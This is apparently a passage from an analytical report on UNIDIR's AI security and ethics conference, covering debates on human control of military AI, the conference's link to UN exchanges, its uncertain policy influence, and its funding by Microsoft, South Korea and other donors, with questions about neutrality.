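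Speakers disagreed most about the role of people. In a message to the conference, the Secretary-General insisted that humans must always keep control of life-and-death decisions. Jovana Davidovic of the Peace Research Institute Oslo said the important thing is that a system carries out what its commander intended, which does not necessarily require a person to press the final button. Afina argued that the laws of war contain no specific obligation to involve a human.

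To make the argument more productive, Davidovic proposed that anyone who demands human involvement should specify its purpose, its form and the point in the process where it applies. A rule meant to prevent accidents might require an operator who can stop the system, while a rule meant to assign blame might only require a record of who approved its use. Phrases such as "meaningful human control" obscure this difference, and Davidovic thought that governments sometimes choose their phrases for political reasons.

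The speakers also disagreed about where states should negotiate. Song Si-jin, South Korea's ambassador, presented the REAIM summits as a place to develop ideas and build norms gradually. Kozyulin warned that states left out of a negotiation have the motive and the standing to contest its results later. Both are probably right, because small groups can move faster but Russia is unlikely to accept rules it did not help write.

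### Why AISE26 followed a UN meeting

In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/58, its second on AI in the military domain. The vote was 167 to 5, according to the United Nations. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States, which had not opposed the first resolution, voted against this one, as did Russia.

The resolution set up three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. In the statement *Other Disarmament Measures and International Security*, the Dutch ambassador told the First Committee that the sponsors wanted the exchanges open to all stakeholders because companies, academics and civil society had contributed so much to the Secretary-General's report.

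UNODA held the exchanges on 15–17 June 2026, and AISE26 opened the next morning, as UNIDIR had announced in February. Officials who had travelled to Geneva for the exchanges could stay two more days for the conference. Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was due to brief the exchanges on their last afternoon and was on stage at AISE26 the following morning.

UNIDIR could also offer outsiders more time. Companies and researchers could attend the exchanges, but UNODA set aside only an hour for them and other organisations to present their own initiatives, whereas they filled most of two days at AISE26.

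The exchanges ended without agreement on what to do. Klare reports that participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge, and that Russia's representative firmly opposed anything binding. Most thought further consultations would be useful. Song, who also spoke at AISE26, proposed that states use the coming months to consider follow-up steps for the General Assembly's autumn session.

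However, this order meant that AISE26 came after the exchanges and couldn't inform them, whereas AISE25 had taken place before the deadline for written views. UNODA had to prepare a summary of the exchanges, but no one was required to pass on what speakers said at AISE26. The conference could therefore influence the autumn session only through diplomats who attended and remembered it.

### Has the conference influenced policy?

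UNIDIR suggests that it has. In the Director's report, UNIDIR calls AISE25 an "ideal platform" for people to refine their responses to the Secretary-General's request for views. On the overview page, UNIDIR says that AISE26 "served as a catalyst for action". Neither passage gives an example of a response that changed or an action that followed.

A citation in an official document would be better evidence. UNODA's agenda for the exchanges mentions neither UNIDIR nor the conference. The government submissions to the Secretary-General's 2025 report are the most likely place to find a citation, but UNIDIR doesn't point to any, though it would have good reason to publicise one. The evidence therefore doesn't show that the conference has influenced policy.

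Influence of this kind is hard to trace, since officials rarely record that a conference changed their minds. The clearest effect so far is on UNIDIR's own programme. *Benchmark III* raised the question of what each layer of governance, from national to global, should deal with, and one of the closing panels at AISE26 was about "a multi-layered approach".

The Director's report gives evidence of wider influence for some of UNIDIR's other work, but no comparable example for AISE25. It cites the paragraph in which the Secretary-General acknowledged the value of a new dashboard on arms flows, and it credits UNIDIR's research on small armed uncrewed boats with prompting a proposal to widen the UN's register of conventional arms.

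## Who pays for the conference, and does that affect its neutrality?

UNIDIR's yearly accounts contain no separate budget for the conference, so they don't show what either edition cost or who paid for it. The accounts list who funds UNIDIR as a whole, and other documents name the funders of the programme behind the conference.

### How UNIDIR gets its money

In 2024 UNIDIR relied on voluntary contributions for 95 per cent of its budget. Its total revenue that year was $14.3 million, the highest in its history, before falling to $12.7 million in 2025.

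The UN's regular budget, which member states have to pay into, supplied about $786,000 of the 2025 total. UNIDIR lists four uses for this grant, and the conference isn't one of them: the Director's post, the Executive Officer's post, quarterly briefings for the UN's regional groups, and three events a year in countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich states. Switzerland belongs to the OECD, so even the money for events couldn't pay for a meeting in Geneva. Voluntary contributions are therefore practically the only source of funding for the conference.

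In 2025, donors tightly earmarked 44 per cent of what they gave UNIDIR, softly earmarked 49 per cent for programmes, and left 7 per cent unrestricted. This was a slight improvement on 2024, when the shares were 59, 36 and 5 per cent. Soft earmarking leaves the Security and Technology Programme some room to choose between a conference, a report and a training course, while under tight earmarking the donor has largely made that choice.

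UNIDIR accepts that the way it is funded affects its independence. In the Director's report for 2023, it warned that unstable funding and a decline in money given without conditions threatened the "autonomy and sustainability" of its research. Its board had just asked governments to attach fewer conditions to their contributions, partly to protect the institute's impartiality.

### Who sponsors the conference?

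UNIDIR credits sponsors at the foot of each edition's web page, under "Funded by" for AISE25 and "With the support of" for AISE26. The sponsors appear there as logos, and the text doesn't identify them or give the amounts.

In the acknowledgements of their 2024 policy brief on RAISE, Afina and Persi Paoli list the funders of the Security and Technology Programme as Microsoft and the governments of Czechia, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. They also say that South Korea and Microsoft supported RAISE. Because UNIDIR ran the first edition of the conference, AISE25, as part of RAISE, these two are its most likely sponsors, but that is an inference. The programme's staff organised both editions, so the programme's funders in those years also paid for the conference indirectly.

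In April 2026, UNIDIR publicly appealed for money for the second edition. Its *Call for financial contributions* (2026) set no minimum gift and offered to display donors' logos on the event page. The money would pay for "complementary" activities: bringing speakers to Geneva, publicity, and publications afterwards. The wording suggests that UNIDIR had already covered the basic costs.

Travel funding matters for a conference that wants to hear under-represented views, because a speaker from Nairobi or Kingston has a much more expensive journey than one who works in Geneva. UNIDIR promised to cover all expenses for only three authors, one for each theme in its call for abstracts.

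The appeal also shows how UNIDIR presents the conference to donors. In it, UNIDIR claimed that AISE25 had "reached over half a million people", which is more than 75 times the number of participants. If UNIDIR counted the second edition in the same way, the conference's reach fell to 320,000. UNIDIR also used the appeal to call AISE26 a "catalyst for action" two months before it opened, and later used the same phrase to describe its results.

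### Microsoft and South Korea

The Director's reports list what each donor gave to UNIDIR, in US dollars. The last column covers only three months, and UNIDIR expected more from several governments later in the year.

| Donor | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 200,000 | 215,000 | 250,000 | 30,000 |
| South Korea | 80,000 | 470,000 | 453,400 | 424,564 |
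| European Union | 1,382,061 | 1,380,473 | 2,026,287 | 3,222,514 |
| Germany | 3,603,276 | 3,422,722 | 1,966,585 | 345,000 |
| United States | 1,182,983 | 1,795,858 | 149,589 | 100,000 |
| China | 25,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | None listed |

Microsoft's 2025 payment was about 2 per cent of UNIDIR's revenue, so the institute could survive losing it. But UNIDIR doesn't say what the payment was for, and if it went to the two-day conference, it could be a large share of that budget.

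Microsoft was already a donor in 2023, the year before UNIDIR launched RAISE, and its payments have grown only slowly since. In 2024, nine companies and other non-state donors together supplied 2 per cent of UNIDIR's donor revenue, and roughly three-quarters of that came from Microsoft. In 2025, Microsoft was the only company among the listed donors.

South Korea's contribution rose almost sixfold in 2024, the year of the Seoul summit, and in 2025 it gave nearly twice as much as Microsoft. South Korea also has a policy on military AI to promote, having co-authored the first General Assembly resolution on the subject and championed the REAIM summits. Concerns about funders' influence on the conference therefore apply to South Korea at least as much as to Microsoft.

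### Less money from governments

The United States froze funding in early 2025, which immediately affected six posts at UNIDIR. The US contribution fell by more than 90 per cent over the year, and UNIDIR refunded the country about $300,000, twice what it gave that year. Germany's contribution fell by almost as much in dollars. Italy, Spain and the European Union gave about $2 million more than in 2024, which offset part of the loss.

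UNIDIR responded by freezing new posts, shortening contracts for vacant ones, putting off any expansion of its offices and allowing only essential travel. It avoided cutting its activities in 2025 by drawing on money left from earlier years. UNIDIR pays its contractors in dollars, which have lost value, and by the time of the report it had budgeted no pay rise for 2026. It admits that this makes it difficult to keep good people in Geneva. Contractors fill most posts in the programme that runs the conference, so the problem could affect the event even if no sponsor withdraws.

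The UN grant is also at risk. A general 20 per cent cut would reduce it to about $629,000, and UNIDIR has asked for an exemption. The Director and the Executive Officer cost about $719,000 in 2025, so the smaller grant wouldn't cover those two posts. UNIDIR would have to make up the difference, and it has little other money that donors haven't earmarked.

In a December 2024 assessment, the UN's disarmament office had instead recommended expanding the grant to cover five more posts, including the head of the Security and Technology Programme. This would have made the conference's chief organiser less dependent on donors, at a modest cost to the UN.

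UNIDIR forecasts a deficit of $4.2 million for 2027, but its revenue forecasts are cautious and have been much too low before. In July 2025 it expected revenue of $5.7 million for 2026, and a year later it expected $14.1 million. Even with the forecast deficit, it would end 2027 with $6.4 million in hand. The conference doesn't seem to be in immediate danger, although UNIDIR can't simply move earmarked savings to it.

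UNIDIR's appeals to donors warrant similar caution. Its *Funding and support* web page lists "funding needs" of $16.9 million for 2026. In the Director's report, that figure is the "aspirational" budget, and a conservative budget is $12.6 million.

In early 2026, the Foundation for the Adaptation of International Geneva made a new contribution of $1.2 million to UNIDIR, more than any other donor that quarter except the European Union. UNIDIR doesn't state what the money was for. According to Kindora's grant listing, *FAIG Project Funding for International Geneva Adaptation*, the foundation supports projects that organisations run from Geneva outside their regular activities. UNIDIR's new AI centre, launched in June 2026, fits this description better than an annual conference does, but the Director's report doesn't connect the contribution to the centre.

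### The argument about neutrality

Microsoft's involvement gives some reason to doubt UNIDIR's description of the conference as a platform for "independent, neutral and expert-led dialogue". The company sells software and cloud computing to armed forces, so it has a commercial interest in any rules on military AI. It helped found RAISE, and two of its employees, Kaja Ciglic and Michael Karimian, are listed as members. Karimian spoke at both editions of the conference and helped review abstracts for the first.

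The reviewing is the most troubling of these roles because it gave a funder's employee some say in who would speak. Karimian was only one of five reviewers, and UNIDIR says they all acted independently, but it would have been easy to choose someone else.

Microsoft can also benefit without influencing anything. In the policy brief, Afina and Persi Paoli offer companies an incentive to contribute, writing that those that take part will affirm their commitment to responsible innovation and so gain the trust of "shareholders, policymakers and users". A sceptic would say this means a company can improve its reputation by appearing at a UN event, regardless of what it sells to armies.

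UNIDIR's main defence is its original case for RAISE, that workable rules need input from companies. Global Issues reported that Gosia Loj, then co-deputy head of the Security and Technology Programme, told AISE25 it was "absolutely indispensable" to involve the tech community from the outset, including in the design of the rules. This is a good argument for inviting companies but a much weaker one for taking their money, since Microsoft's engineers would have the same expertise if Microsoft paid nothing.

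UNIDIR has guiding principles for dealing with companies and other non-state donors, which it had revised by 2023. The Director's reports mention these principles but don't explain what they require, so an outsider can't tell from the reports whether UNIDIR would refuse a gift from an arms manufacturer or let a donor's employee review abstracts. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) has published its own *Policy on ethical Due Diligence on financial sponsorship*, which sets out principles for judging individual donations and a procedure for deciding on them.

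UNIDIR also points to the breadth of its support, which came from 44 donors in 2025, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. But the European Union and seven Western governments (Germany, Switzerland, Norway, Italy, Canada, Spain and the Netherlands) provided more than three-quarters of all voluntary contributions. Russia gave $100,000 and China gave $20,000. Microsoft gave more than any permanent member except the United Kingdom. The figures are therefore much stronger evidence that UNIDIR depends on the West than that it depends on Microsoft.

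Finally, UNIDIR relies on disclaimers. Besides the one for RAISE members, it attached a notice to the AISE26 programme saying that speakers' views aren't necessarily those of UNIDIR or its sponsors. These disclaimers protect UNIDIR from being associated with Microsoft's opinions, and equally protect Microsoft from being associated with other people's, but they don't affect who chooses the topics.

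The programmes are better evidence, and fairly reassuring. Karimian was Microsoft's only speaker and shared the stage with four other panellists both times. UNIDIR gave longer individual slots to people from Advai and Google, neither of which is listed among its donors for 2025. All six governments on the closing panel of AISE25 gave money that year, but Pakistan gave only $5,000. Brazil, Egypt and Kenya all had officials in prominent slots at AISE26 though none of them is on UNIDIR's list of donors since 2023, so a government evidently doesn't have to donate to get such a slot.

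The content of the 2024 brief is harder to interpret. Some of its recommendations would constrain companies, such as red lines on certain uses and guidelines for buying military AI. Others would suit a multinational well. Afina and Persi Paoli want states to recognise one another's regulations, which would make it cheaper to comply in many countries, and warn that red lines shouldn't rest on "exaggerated fears". People with no connection to Microsoft hold these views too, and the brief doesn't record who proposed what at Bellagio.

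There is no good evidence that a funder has changed the conference's programme or conclusions. A subtler effect is possible, because UNIDIR wants more companies to attend and contribute, and so has a reason not to embarrass them. It says that it "actively seeks" money from the private sector, and Persi Paoli said at the launch of the AI centre that its engagement would expand "especially with industry". The appeal for AISE26 stayed open until 24 May 2026, but the latest donor list stops at the end of March. Any gifts that companies made in response after March should first appear in the Director's report for 2026, due in 2027.
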